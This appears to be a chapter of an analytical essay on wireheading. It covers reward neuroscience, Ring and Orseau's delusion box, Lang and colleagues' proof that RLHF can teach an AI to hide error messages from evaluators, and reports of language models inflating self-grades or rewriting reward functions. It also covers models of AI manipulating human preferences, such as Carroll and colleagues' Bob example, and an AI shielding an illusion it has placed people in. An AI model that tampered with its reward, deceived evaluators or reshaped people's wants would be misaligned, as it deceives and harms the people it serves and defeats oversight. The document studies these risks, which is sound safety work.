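Stimulating the reward system may not always require surgery. *Non-invasive Ultrasonic Neuromodulation of the Human Nucleus Accumbens Impacts Reward Sensitivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers aimed focused ultrasound through the skulls of 26 healthy adults before they played a learning game. Afterwards the volunteers responded differently to winning, for instance in how often they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded. Changing how people learn from reward is far from producing bliss, but the result makes operating on every person look less essential to the wireheading argument.

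### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into two processes, which they call "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting" makes something seize attention and seem worth pursuing. "Liking" is the reaction to the reward itself, which people feel as pleasure when it becomes conscious. The two normally occur together, so it took experiments to separate them.

Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, much as human babies do. After damage to the pathway that carries the brain chemical dopamine, rats stop wanting food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But they still react as though they like food squirted into their mouths, as Macmillan's *12-6 Reward* notes.

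Electrical stimulation of parts of the hypothalamus makes a well-fed rat eat. Shizgal reports that the rat's expressions of liking don't become stronger and may even weaken, which suggests that the stimulation doesn't work by making food more enjoyable.

Shizgal also cites evidence from people. When researchers partly blocked dopamine production in volunteers, drug cravings decreased, but the reported high did not reliably decrease. Long-term drug users often describe intense cravings for a drug that no longer gives them any euphoria.

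One explanation for this comes from machine learning. A common learning algorithm compares the reward an agent receives with the reward it predicted, and uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to update its estimate of an action's value. The firing of dopamine cells in the midbrain closely resembles this error signal. If an electrode sets off the same burst of firing, every press registers as better than expected, so the estimated value of pressing rises whether or not the rat enjoys anything. On this view, Shizgal says, the rat is the victim of "a hallucination of value". However, the simplest version of the theory predicts that weak and strong currents will eventually seem equally valuable, whereas rats with long experience of both still prefer the strong one.

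Self-stimulation may still be pleasurable even if wanting and liking are distinct. Roy Wise, another reward researcher, disputes Berridge's reading of the experiments, and some patients said that the current felt good. An electrode also excites every kind of cell near its tip. Pallikaras and Shizgal propose that dopamine cells and other fibres in the medial forebrain bundle send separate reward signals that converge later, so the current may have several effects at once.

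### Which target an optimiser would choose

An AI scored on what people choose or ask for would do very well with electrodes that increase wanting. It could wire up a population that demanded stimulation all day and enjoyed little of it. By its own measure this would be a triumph, since nobody would ever ask for anything else. (The section on systems trained on engagement and approval asks whether users of AI companions show a milder version of this gap.)

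An AI scored on felt pleasure would have to target different sites from those Olds stimulated. Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, injected an opioid drug into different parts of the rat nucleus accumbens. In a zone of about one cubic millimetre, the drug strengthened the rats' liking reactions to sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, it made them eat more without strengthening those reactions. Intervening in some places therefore probably does intensify pleasure, but these places are small, and reaching them takes more precision than Olds had.

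Designers who measured brain activity could easily pick the wrong signal. Dopamine is the obvious candidate because it is popularly thought of as the pleasure chemical. Drugs that boost dopamine briefly lift mood, but Pallikaras and Shizgal find little evidence that these drugs relieve depression. They also note that depressed people rate sugar solutions about as pleasant as other people do, and differ more in how much effort they will make for a reward.

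All this makes the narrow case harder than Bostrom's example suggests, but doesn't rule it out. An AI capable of surgery on eight billion people could presumably also locate a target of one cubic millimetre in each brain.

### Whether the happiness would last

People usually get used to good fortune. A pay rise or a new house lifts their mood for a while before it drifts back towards a personal set point. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. Whether it rules out permanent bliss depends on how the brain counteracts shifts away from that set point.

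Suppose mood *m* moves back towards a set point *b* at a rate *k*, while stimulation pushes it up with strength *s*:

daily change in mood = *k*·(*b* − *m*) + *s*

Under constant stimulation, mood settles at *b* + *s*/*k*. If *k* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, mood stays 2 points above the set point while the current is on. A set point alone therefore does not prevent lasting happiness.

Tolerance is more of a problem. Suppose the brain builds up a counterforce *c* that reduces the net push to *s* − *c*, and *c* grows each day by a tenth of the net push. Under constant stimulation, *c* eventually equals *s* and mood returns to where it began. If the AI then switches off the current, the counterforce remains for a while and pushes mood below the set point, which is withdrawal. To hold mood 2 points up, the AI has to keep the net push at 1, so it must raise *s* by 0.1 every day. A strength that starts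 at 1 reaches 11 after 100 days and 366 after ten years. No brain could withstand that for long. But if the counterforce can never cancel more than half of the push, a strength of 2 is enough to keep mood at that level permanently.

Drugs such as heroin and amphetamine produce tolerance and withdrawal. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, asserts that electrodes cause neither, and Olds's rats give him some support. Their lever pressing stayed steady for months, and one rat produced the same response curve every day for eight months. The first rat in Olds's lever box also showed little sign of withdrawal. When Olds cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

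However, steady pressing is evidence of steady wanting, which can outlast pleasure, as it does in the drug users who crave without euphoria. The depressed patients offer some evidence about mood itself, since their relief could last while the current was on and ended soon after it stopped. The first equation predicts this if stimulation doesn't move the set point. But relieving an illness may differ from holding a healthy person above their normal mood. To settle the question, researchers would have to stimulate people for years and measure enjoyment separately from demand.

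Olds's results also bear on the budget example in the previous section, where manipulation wins because its returns stay constant. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough, even over 48 hours. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. At some septal sites, rats reached their full rate at a current of 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. So an AI probably couldn't get constant returns by turning up the current on people it had already wired.

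### Proposals for a benign version

Pearce accepts that the lever-pressing rat is horrifying, but he argues that it suffers from runaway wanting and that critics are wrong to use it as a picture of a happier species. His proposal, paradise engineering, is to raise the genetic set point around which mood varies, so that ordinary experience is never miserable but people still respond to events. He points out that some people already have unusually high set points and live active, sociable, intelligent lives, and he sees no biological reason why everyone couldn't.

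The happiest people alive are good evidence that people can function well at that level of happiness, but much weaker evidence that people could function well at levels nobody has reached, or without any low moods. The genetics is also daunting, as Pearce acknowledges, because thousands of variants each have a small effect on wellbeing. He also concedes that one version of his project would count as wireheading in the bad sense, because increasing liking while eliminating wanting would leave a creature that felt wonderful but had no motivation to do anything.

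Some critics compare paradise engineering to an AI that hacks its reward. Pearce replies that reward hacking requires a gap between a designer's goal and the proxy used to measure it, and that evolution never had human flourishing as a goal, so our feelings aren't a proxy for it. This reply is reasonable when people choose to alter their own moods, but it doesn't help when an AI alters them, because the AI's designers are then using the mood score as a proxy for their goal.

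Gómez-Emilsson, a consciousness researcher, worries more than Pearce about people getting stuck. He distinguishes "fast" euphoria, which resembles the effect of stimulants, from the "slow" euphoria of deep relaxation and from a "spiritual" kind. He thinks maximising only one of them is dangerous, and that fast euphoria is the worst because it reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time. It also narrows their sense of self to the present. Someone who normally saves for retirement may, on methamphetamine, be unable to identify with their future self beyond the next few hours.

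His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria makes itself harder to sustain and the next kind easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are energetic in the morning, creative in the afternoon and blissfully relaxed at night. They work, see friends and never feel compelled to stay in one state.

Nobody knows how to build such a brain, and Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to take billions of dollars and possibly centuries. He also fears that minds that don't care how they feel might crowd out the happy ones, because they can put all their resources into surviving and copying themselves. He hopes that wireheads could earn a living by exploring new states of consciousness and selling what they learn, which would require a large market for such information.

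An AI might solve the engineering problems much sooner, but it would have little reason to choose Gómez-Emilsson's design. He wants wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world and to be able to leave any state of mind they get stuck in. Neither requirement follows from a goal of maximising happiness, and people who can leave a blissful state might do so, which would reduce the happiness the AI is trying to maximise.

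## Simulated worlds and delusion boxes

Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world, but an AI that maximises happiness might produce more of it by giving people an inaccurate one. People can only react to what they see and hear, so the AI could change what reaches their senses and leave their brains alone. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out when a machine would do this to itself. Much of their reasoning also applies to machines that do it to people, which they didn't discuss.

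### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

Ring and Orseau base their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, treats shorter programs as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

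Normally, an agent sends an action to its environment at each step and gets an observation back. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box, which runs a program that can change each observation before it reaches the agent. Each action consists of a move in the inner environment and the code for the box to run. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. A cleaning robot with a delusion box could clean the kitchen, or it could program the box so that its camera always showed a clean kitchen.

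Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A number that arrives with each observation | Changes the number to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Produces observations it can always predict |
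| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Avoids using it constantly |

Suppose the reward-seeker thinks there is a probability *P* that it has a delusion box, and expects an average reward of *r* if it has one but doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box earns 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at least *P*. Ignoring the box earns *r* if it exists. If it doesn't exist, Ring and Orseau generously allow that honest work might earn the maximum of 1, so the expected reward from ignoring it is at most *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

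*P* > *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*), which simplifies to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that earns no reward from honest work (*r* = 0) uses the box by the time it is 50% sure that it has one. This threshold rises to 67% if *r* is 0.5 and 91% if *r* is 0.9. Higher reward from honest work can delay the switch but not prevent it, because the threshold stays below 100% as long as *r* is below 1, and the agent can explore until it is sure. The switch may also come earlier, since an agent that expected to earn 0.5 whether or not the box existed would switch at 50% rather than 67%.

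The goal-seeker needs much less confidence that it has a delusion box, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step. If real success takes five steps and faking it takes one, the agent tries to use the box once it thinks the chance of having one is above 1 in 16.

The knowledge-seeker is different because the box gives it no new information about the world. It learns most from observations it didn't expect, but the box only runs a program that the agent wrote. While running, that program also hides the inner environment, from which the agent could learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for general AI. But its only goal is knowledge, not human happiness, so this doesn't help designers who want a safe happiness maximiser.

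Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because the reasoning isn't always rigorous enough for theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker, for example, covers an ideal version that already knows its environment. They expect that a version that has to learn would eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

An agent that uses the delusion box can still act to protect itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive, since it receives the maximum reward for as long as nobody alters its code. It can also keep watching for threats, because it only has to fake the reward, not the rest of what it sees. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have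 to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users.

### Experiments on machines that can raise their own reward

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting gave language models a very simple delusion box, since each model could choose the number it received as its reward. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. The self-grading prompt was the same whether or not the grade counted as reward, so any extra grade inflation when it counted came from the model's control over its reward.

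The models inflated their grades most on tasks where good work is hardest to define. On film reviews, the average grade was only about 0.20 above the true score, far less than on summaries. Models that inflated their grades sometimes still did the task. Mistral, for example, inflated its grades for arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

A reward with a fixed maximum might seem safer, since it limits what an agent can gain by faking it. Metoyer tested this with the simulated agents that had three needs and, in some runs, a button that reset them all. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent's reward for satisfaction at each step is the amount by which its drive falls. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can't exceed 0.75 however often the agent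 presses the button. By contrast, an agent that pressed the button once or twice and also solved the task could earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts.

The agents with the button nearly always failed anyway. When Metoyer replayed them, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward available from satisfaction alone. They had picked up the key in at least 73% of training episodes but opened the door in no more than 17%. In a second task, with a ball behind a locked door, all 20 training runs without the button succeeded, but none of the 20 with it did. On the first task, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with only the task reward and no satisfaction signal, compared with 1 of 20 with both the signal and the button. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised that to only 3 of 20.

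Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that an agent pressing buttons at random already keeps its needs low and so has little to learn from. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a related problem in agents built on language models. Those agents start out competent enough to find a strategy that gets a reasonably high reward, and they settle on it before they discover the safe one.

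Language models sometimes tamper with their reward without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions. They did this less than 1% of the time in the test environments, but further training didn't eliminate it. The review calls the finding striking but warns that ordinary training may never create such conditions.

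These experiments are reasonable evidence that learning algorithms exploit a tampering channel when researchers provide one, but weak evidence about wireheading of people. No person's experience affected the reward in Africa and Ting's experiment or in Metoyer's, and no system had to build an illusion or keep anyone from seeing through it. The needs of Metoyer's agents are three numbers that a button sets to zero, though the agents may sound like contented wireheads who neglect everything else. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, such as those of humans.

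### From deluded machines to deluded people

An AI whose job is to satisfy people can put a delusion box in more than one place. The world affects what a person sees, which affects how satisfied they are. A survey answer or sensor reading then gives the AI a score for that satisfaction. If the AI puts the box between the person and itself, it can forge the reading, which is agent wireheading. The person may be miserable, or may never notice. If it puts the box between the world and the person, the reading is still accurate and the person really is satisfied, but by things that aren't happening.

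Whether the AI tampers with the measurement of satisfaction or with the person depends on what its designers score. An AI whose only goal is a high reading can do either, though forging a number is probably easier than fooling a person for years. An AI whose goal is the satisfaction itself gains nothing from a forged number, so it has to act on the person.

The AI wouldn't share the illusion. Even Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker keeps its view of the world, and an AI that runs an illusion for someone else needs that view more, because it has to know which facts to hide, keep the equipment working and notice when somebody becomes suspicious.

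The biggest change to the proof is that the box no longer guarantees a perfect score. Ring and Orseau's agent simply writes down a 1. An AI that works through people has to cause their satisfaction, and they may get bored or find out. Suppose people in the illusion reach an average satisfaction of *b*, and *P* is now the AI's probability that it can create the illusion at all. Replacing the 1 that the box earned with *b* gives a new threshold:

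*P* > 1/(1 + *b* − *r*)

| Average satisfaction without the illusion (*r*) | Threshold if *b* = 1 | Threshold if *b* = 0.9 | Threshold if *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 91% | never | never |

A small risk of discovery can make a difference here. If an illusion would satisfy people perfectly but has a 10% chance of failing and leaving them with a satisfaction of 0, *b* is 0.9. An AI that could give people real lives worth 0.9 would then gain nothing by deceiving them. Ring and Orseau's agent is always tempted, because its box beats any honest result short of perfection, whereas the temptation to deceive people disappears once *b* is no higher than *r*. (The cost of the illusion would lower *b* further, and the cost of improving real lives would count on the other side.)

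The basic incentive therefore carries over, with the extra condition that the illusion must satisfy people better than the AI's best attempt at improving their lives. The earlier budget example suggests this is likely once the AI has made the easy improvements, because the next one would add little while a good illusion might still add a lot.

The result about survival also partly applies here. An AI that keeps people in a successful illusion has little left to gain and a lot to lose, so it would protect the illusion from anyone who might end it. If its score requires living people, it would protect them too.

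In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent that chooses the box is also the one that ends up deluded, but people in an illusion may never have chosen it. This affects premise 3. An AI that changes what people want removes their objection to the life it gives them, while an AI that deceives them can leave the objection in place. The novelist with forged fan letters might still say that she would hate to live on forged fan letters. She doesn't object to her own life because she doesn't know that her letters are forged. If she says she is happy with her life, she is approving of a life she doesn't have, so her approval is a much less convincing defence of the AI.

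### How much of the world to fake

The most familiar picture of a delusion box is a full simulation, in which a computer supplies everything a person sees, hears and touches. This would be very demanding, because the AI would have to give every sense consistent input for decades and also provide other people. It could simulate them, or it could put many real people in the same simulated world. The second option is less bleak because people's friendships would be real.

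Selective deception is much less work, because the AI leaves most of a person's evidence alone and changes only what matters most to their satisfaction. But it is harder to keep consistent, because the true evidence can contradict the false evidence. For example, an investor is easy to fool with invented profits until they try to buy a house with them. The AI would have to keep adding to the deception, or steer people away from anything that might expose it.

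*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how ordinary training can reward selective deception. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's attempts at a task and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the case the paper analyses, the AI sees the whole situation but the evaluator sees only part of it.

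In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator reads a log. The AI can add a short command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the AI learns to hide errors. The researchers calculated how suspicious the evaluator would have to be to prevent this. In their simulations, the AI changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion they predicted.

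Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not the best behaviour. It assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator. An AI that learns perfectly from this feedback must then show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better by making the evaluator overestimate the AI's results. Overjustification means sacrificing real results so that the evaluator doesn't underestimate the AI. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

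An error message missing from a log is a very small delusion box, but it shows that an AI can come to deceive people without anyone giving it that goal. The proof requires only that the AI's score depends on how things look to someone who can't see everything. As a model of wireheading, this work has limits. The evaluator in the simulations was a formula with fixed preferences, and the AI had to do well in comparisons rather than make anyone content. Lang and colleagues also left out AI systems that report directly to people. They mention one that manages your assets and falsely assures you that they are growing.

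A virtual life that someone has chosen is different from both kinds of deception. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that he knows films are make-believe, so watching one changes his picture of make-believe worlds but not of the real one. Similarly, someone who knowingly lives in a virtual world, and can leave it, is no more deluded than a person watching a film. However, a novelist who knows that her readers are computer characters may get less satisfaction from their letters than if she thought the readers were real. An AI that maximises her satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make her forget that she had entered a simulation, and to remove the exit.

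### Hibbard's reply, and whether it protects people

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the delusion box to the experience machine, philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that offers the most pleasant delusions available. They write that a reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, but an agent that cares about the state of the world would refuse. Hibbard had already proposed the second kind of agent in reply to Ring and Orseau. The section on refusal and approval covers whether people would enter.

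Hibbard's agent first uses its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, then calculates its utility from that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his model rather than the sight of them, so a convincing video of happy dogs would only make him lose track of the real ones.

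A toy example shows how this removes the incentive for self-delusion. The agent's world has three switches that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent can watch two of the switches, and scores a point each time it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also use a delusion box to replace its view of the two switches with anything it chooses. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard calculates that the agent guesses correctly 99% of the time if it keeps watching but only 50% of the time if it fakes its view, so it doesn't use the delusion box.

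Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for agents in general. He also acknowledges that the designers have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't learned yet, and that in a world without chance, the agent could stop watching once it had learned the pattern, since it would have nothing left to check. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but says that an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

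This is a good answer to Ring and Orseau, but it protects only the AI's view of the world. Hibbard lists people's "health, wealth and happiness" among the things that designers might ask an agent to look for in its model. Suppose that the agent scores a point whenever John Smith is happy. If it puts John in a perfect simulation, he will be happy, and an accurate model will record that he is. The agent has not deluded itself. It has a strong reason to keep watching him closely, so that it notices if the simulation begins to fail.

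Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent has no direct incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on parts of the world that the delusion leaves unchanged. They also show that the incentive returns if the utility includes the deluded signal. The same distinction applies to people's health and happiness. John's blood pressure depends mainly on his body, so showing him false test results doesn't improve it. But his happiness depends on what he believes, so a false belief can raise it. Similarly, an AI that maximises the novelist's happiness about her book sales can succeed by forging the figures, which wouldn't work if it maximised the actual sales.

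Hibbard's design might even make the wireheading of people more likely. A reward-seeking AI that fakes its readings no longer needs to satisfy anyone, whereas an agent of Hibbard's kind with the goal of human happiness still has to make people happy, which it could do by deceiving them. Solving agent wireheading could therefore remove an obstacle to the outcome that the convergence claim predicts.

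An AI that learns its goal from people, instead of being given one, can tamper with the evidence it learns from. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent is two-thirds sure that losing is bad and one-third sure that losing is good. It loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report the highest reward. A high reward after a loss is what it would see if losing were good, so it concludes that losing is good and that it has succeeded. An AI that wasn't sure what people wanted could similarly arrange the evidence so that they seemed to want something easy. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to bar actions that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. But their proof that this works assumes that the person judging the AI sees the true state of the world, and that any tampering happens to the judgement on its way to the AI. It doesn't directly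 cover a deluded person, who gives an honest judgement of a false picture.

Hibbard admitted in 2012 that the AI might also alter the people it learns from. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he calls this another form of wireheading and illustrates it with a drawing of an AI performing brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. Hibbard's remedy is to judge possible futures by people's present values. The AI builds a model of each person as they are now, lets the model explore a simulation of a possible future, and asks it to rate that future between 0 and 1. Since the ratings reflect present values, the AI can't raise its ratings by changing what people will value later.

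This could also protect people from delusion boxes, provided the AI shows the models enough. A model of the novelist that saw her future life only as she would experience it would see happy readers and many letters, and might give that life a 1, but if it could also look around from the outside, it would find a machine writing the letters. Hibbard lets the models steer their own tours, but each tour covers only a short period, in which a good illusion might be hard to spot.

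Hibbard opposed freezing people's values permanently because he thought a world run on its inhabitants' old values would be a catastrophe. He asked whether anyone would want today's world to follow the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals, which means it also learns any changes in them that it caused.

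## Changing what people want so that they are satisfied

An AI that keeps relearning people's values can gain by changing them. In May 2007 a user called DanielLC, on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, raised this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is to satisfy everyone's preferences as fully as possible. He asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences, if the aim is to make them and the universe match. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) applied the question to a superintelligent AI and tried several ways of writing its goal.

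### Wei Dai's three formulas

Each formula scores a whole history of the world, *w*, by adding up how well *w* satisfies people's preferences. The formulas differ in which people they count.

*U*(*w*) counts everyone who exists at any time in *w*, but the AI's actions affect who exists and what they want. Wei Dai points out that the AI might kill everyone alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade existing people to be happier with the universe as it is.

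*U′*(*w*) counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. The AI no longer gains by replacing them, but its goal now changes whenever somebody is born or dies. Suppose that everyone alive today wants to keep a forest, and that the next generation will want a city there. The AI plans to keep the forest, but it predicts that it will cut the forest down once it counts the next generation instead. That would be a mistake by its present goal, so it has a reason to rewrite itself now.

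The rewritten goal is *U″*(*w*), which permanently counts the people who were alive when it was rewritten. This goal is stable, but it lets one generation's preferences govern the whole future. Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want this. The first commenter, wedrifid, was content with it because many people alive today care about future generations, so the goal would still reflect that concern.

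Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that only a badly programmed AI would move from *U′* to *U″*, since a goal that varies with time is different from one fixed at a single time. Whether he is right depends on how the AI scores the future. If it scores the entire future by the people alive now, it has a reason to fix the list. If it scores each moment by the people alive then and adds up the scores, it has no such reason, but DanielLC's problem returns, because the AI can raise later scores by making later people easy to satisfy.

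Wei Dai hoped that an approach from the economist Robin Hanson, which counts everyone who has lived, will live or could have lived, might help. A commenter called RobinZ noted that giving equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences achieves nothing, because each set has an exact opposite that cancels it. Hanson replied that creating the beings that existing beings would want to exist could break the tie. The outcome would then depend again on what existing people want, which leaves open the question of whether the AI may change what they want.

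Hal Finney was less worried than the others. He thought there were probably strong limits to how far anyone could persuade people, and he noted the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as you find it. Wei Dai answered that an AI that couldn't persuade people would alter them physically. He also described a scenario in which the AI builds a second AI to advise it, the second AI alters the first to be perfectly satisfied with the world, and both shut down. This is agent wireheading, and it would leave humanity unchanged.

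The formulas so far give each person one fixed set of preferences. In the same thread, LauraABJ said a far worse problem was that one person's preferences vary with their environment and brain chemistry. A friend of hers had been addicted to heroin and knew he was wasting away, but didn't care as long as he had the drug. She predicted that a few rounds of "maximizing changing utilities" would leave everyone wireheaded one way or another.

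### Russell's version of the worry

Stuart Russell has proposed that AI should aim to satisfy human preferences. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) describes his plan for machines that pursue this goal without knowing for certain what those preferences are, and that have to look to people for guidance. Russell argues that this uncertainty will keep the machines safe.

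He also sees how such a machine could go wrong. According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, he asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B. The switch usually looks like a loss by that person's current standards. If our novelist came to prefer watching television, she would be satisfied more often, but she would stop writing novels, which she cares about now. Her reason to refuse the switch doesn't apply to a machine that serves whatever preferences people end up with.

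A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences still has an incentive to change them. It can resolve its uncertainty by asking people what they want, or by giving them simple wants that it already knows how to satisfy.

### A model in which preferences can change

Russell is a co-author of the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which turns this worry into mathematics. The standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, allows many reward functions. It consists of

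(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*)

- *S* is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A single one is written θ.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T* gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- *R*(*s*, *a*; θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* in state *s*.

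A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects their judgement, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn about their judgements at that moment. They accept that this combines things that should be separate, and say that existing techniques do the same. So in this model, a delusion that changes how someone scores the AI's actions can count as a change of reward function.

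Real-time reward over *H* steps is then

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁; θ₁) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ₋₁; θₕ₋₁), where *h* = *H*

A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximises this sum, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time. Porter's reading of *U′* has the same structure, with successive generations in place of successive versions of one person.

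To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with an "inaction policy" that always does nothing. A policy exerts preference influence if it makes some sequences of preferences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … more or less likely than they would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it exerts such influence, even as an unintended side effect.

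"Doing nothing" is easy to define in a toy model but hard to define in real life. Researchers who study how much social media feeds amplify content have compared those feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other platforms and no platform. The choice of baseline matters a lot for an AI that most people use all day, because nobody knows what those people would have wanted without it.

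The AI can change people's preferences without arguing with them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a robot helps a human play the cooking game Overcooked. The player at first enjoys carrying only plates, but carrying either plates or onions makes them enjoy that job more. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who loves carrying onions can get more enjoyment from the same game. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions.

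### Bob's scores in full

The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories has one outside state, two cognitive states and two actions. The running totals for influencing him at every step were −100, 0 and +100. To judge whether influencing him is worthwhile, we also need the score for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues give it in an example they describe as mathematically identical, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana off the sofa. The scores are as follows.

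| | AI does nothing | AI influences |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Changed preferences | −100 | +100 |

Leaving Bob alone for *H* steps earns 10*H*. Influencing him at every step earns 100*H* − 200.

| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob is therefore the better choice at any horizon longer than two steps. Once he has changed, stopping is never better, even at the last step, because the new Bob rates being left alone at −100.

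A stronger objection from Bob only lengthens the horizon at which the AI converts him. If he scored the first exposure at −10,000, the AI would leave him alone for horizons of up to 112 steps and convert him at any longer one. Carroll and colleagues consider letting Bob raise his objection as the horizon grows, so that it always outweighs the later gains. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and each could keep raising his scores to exceed the other's indefinitely.

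Diana's case has the same numbers, yet many people would be glad of a trainer who got them off the sofa. So an AI, or its designers, can't work out from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. The model also doesn't let people directly score the change itself. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for research on "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how one's own preferences should change. Bob's −100 is a crude substitute, since he applies it to the AI's action and not to becoming a different person.

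### When influence must eventually win

Bob's result could depend on the particular numbers, so Carroll and colleagues prove a more general one. Their Theorem 1 covers cases with two reward functions, the original θ₁ and a changed θ₂. Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. The theorem's condition is

*r̄*(after the change) − max *r̄*(without the change) > ε, for some ε > 0

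The first term is the average reward that some policy can earn starting just after the influence, when the person is at θ₂. The second is the best average reward that any policy can earn from the start while the person stays at θ₁. If the condition holds, then whenever the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

The proof constructs a policy that beats every policy without influence. It reaches the point where influence is possible as fast as it can, changes the person, and then collects the higher average score. Reaching that point and overriding the person's objection may lower the total score a lot, but that loss happens only once, while the advantage grows with every further step. Because there are finitely many policies without influence, some horizon is long enough for the constructed policy to beat them all. The advantage per step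 can be tiny. If the converted Bob scored each later exposure at 11 instead of 100, only one point more than the original Bob gives to being left alone, influence would still win at any horizon above 111 steps.

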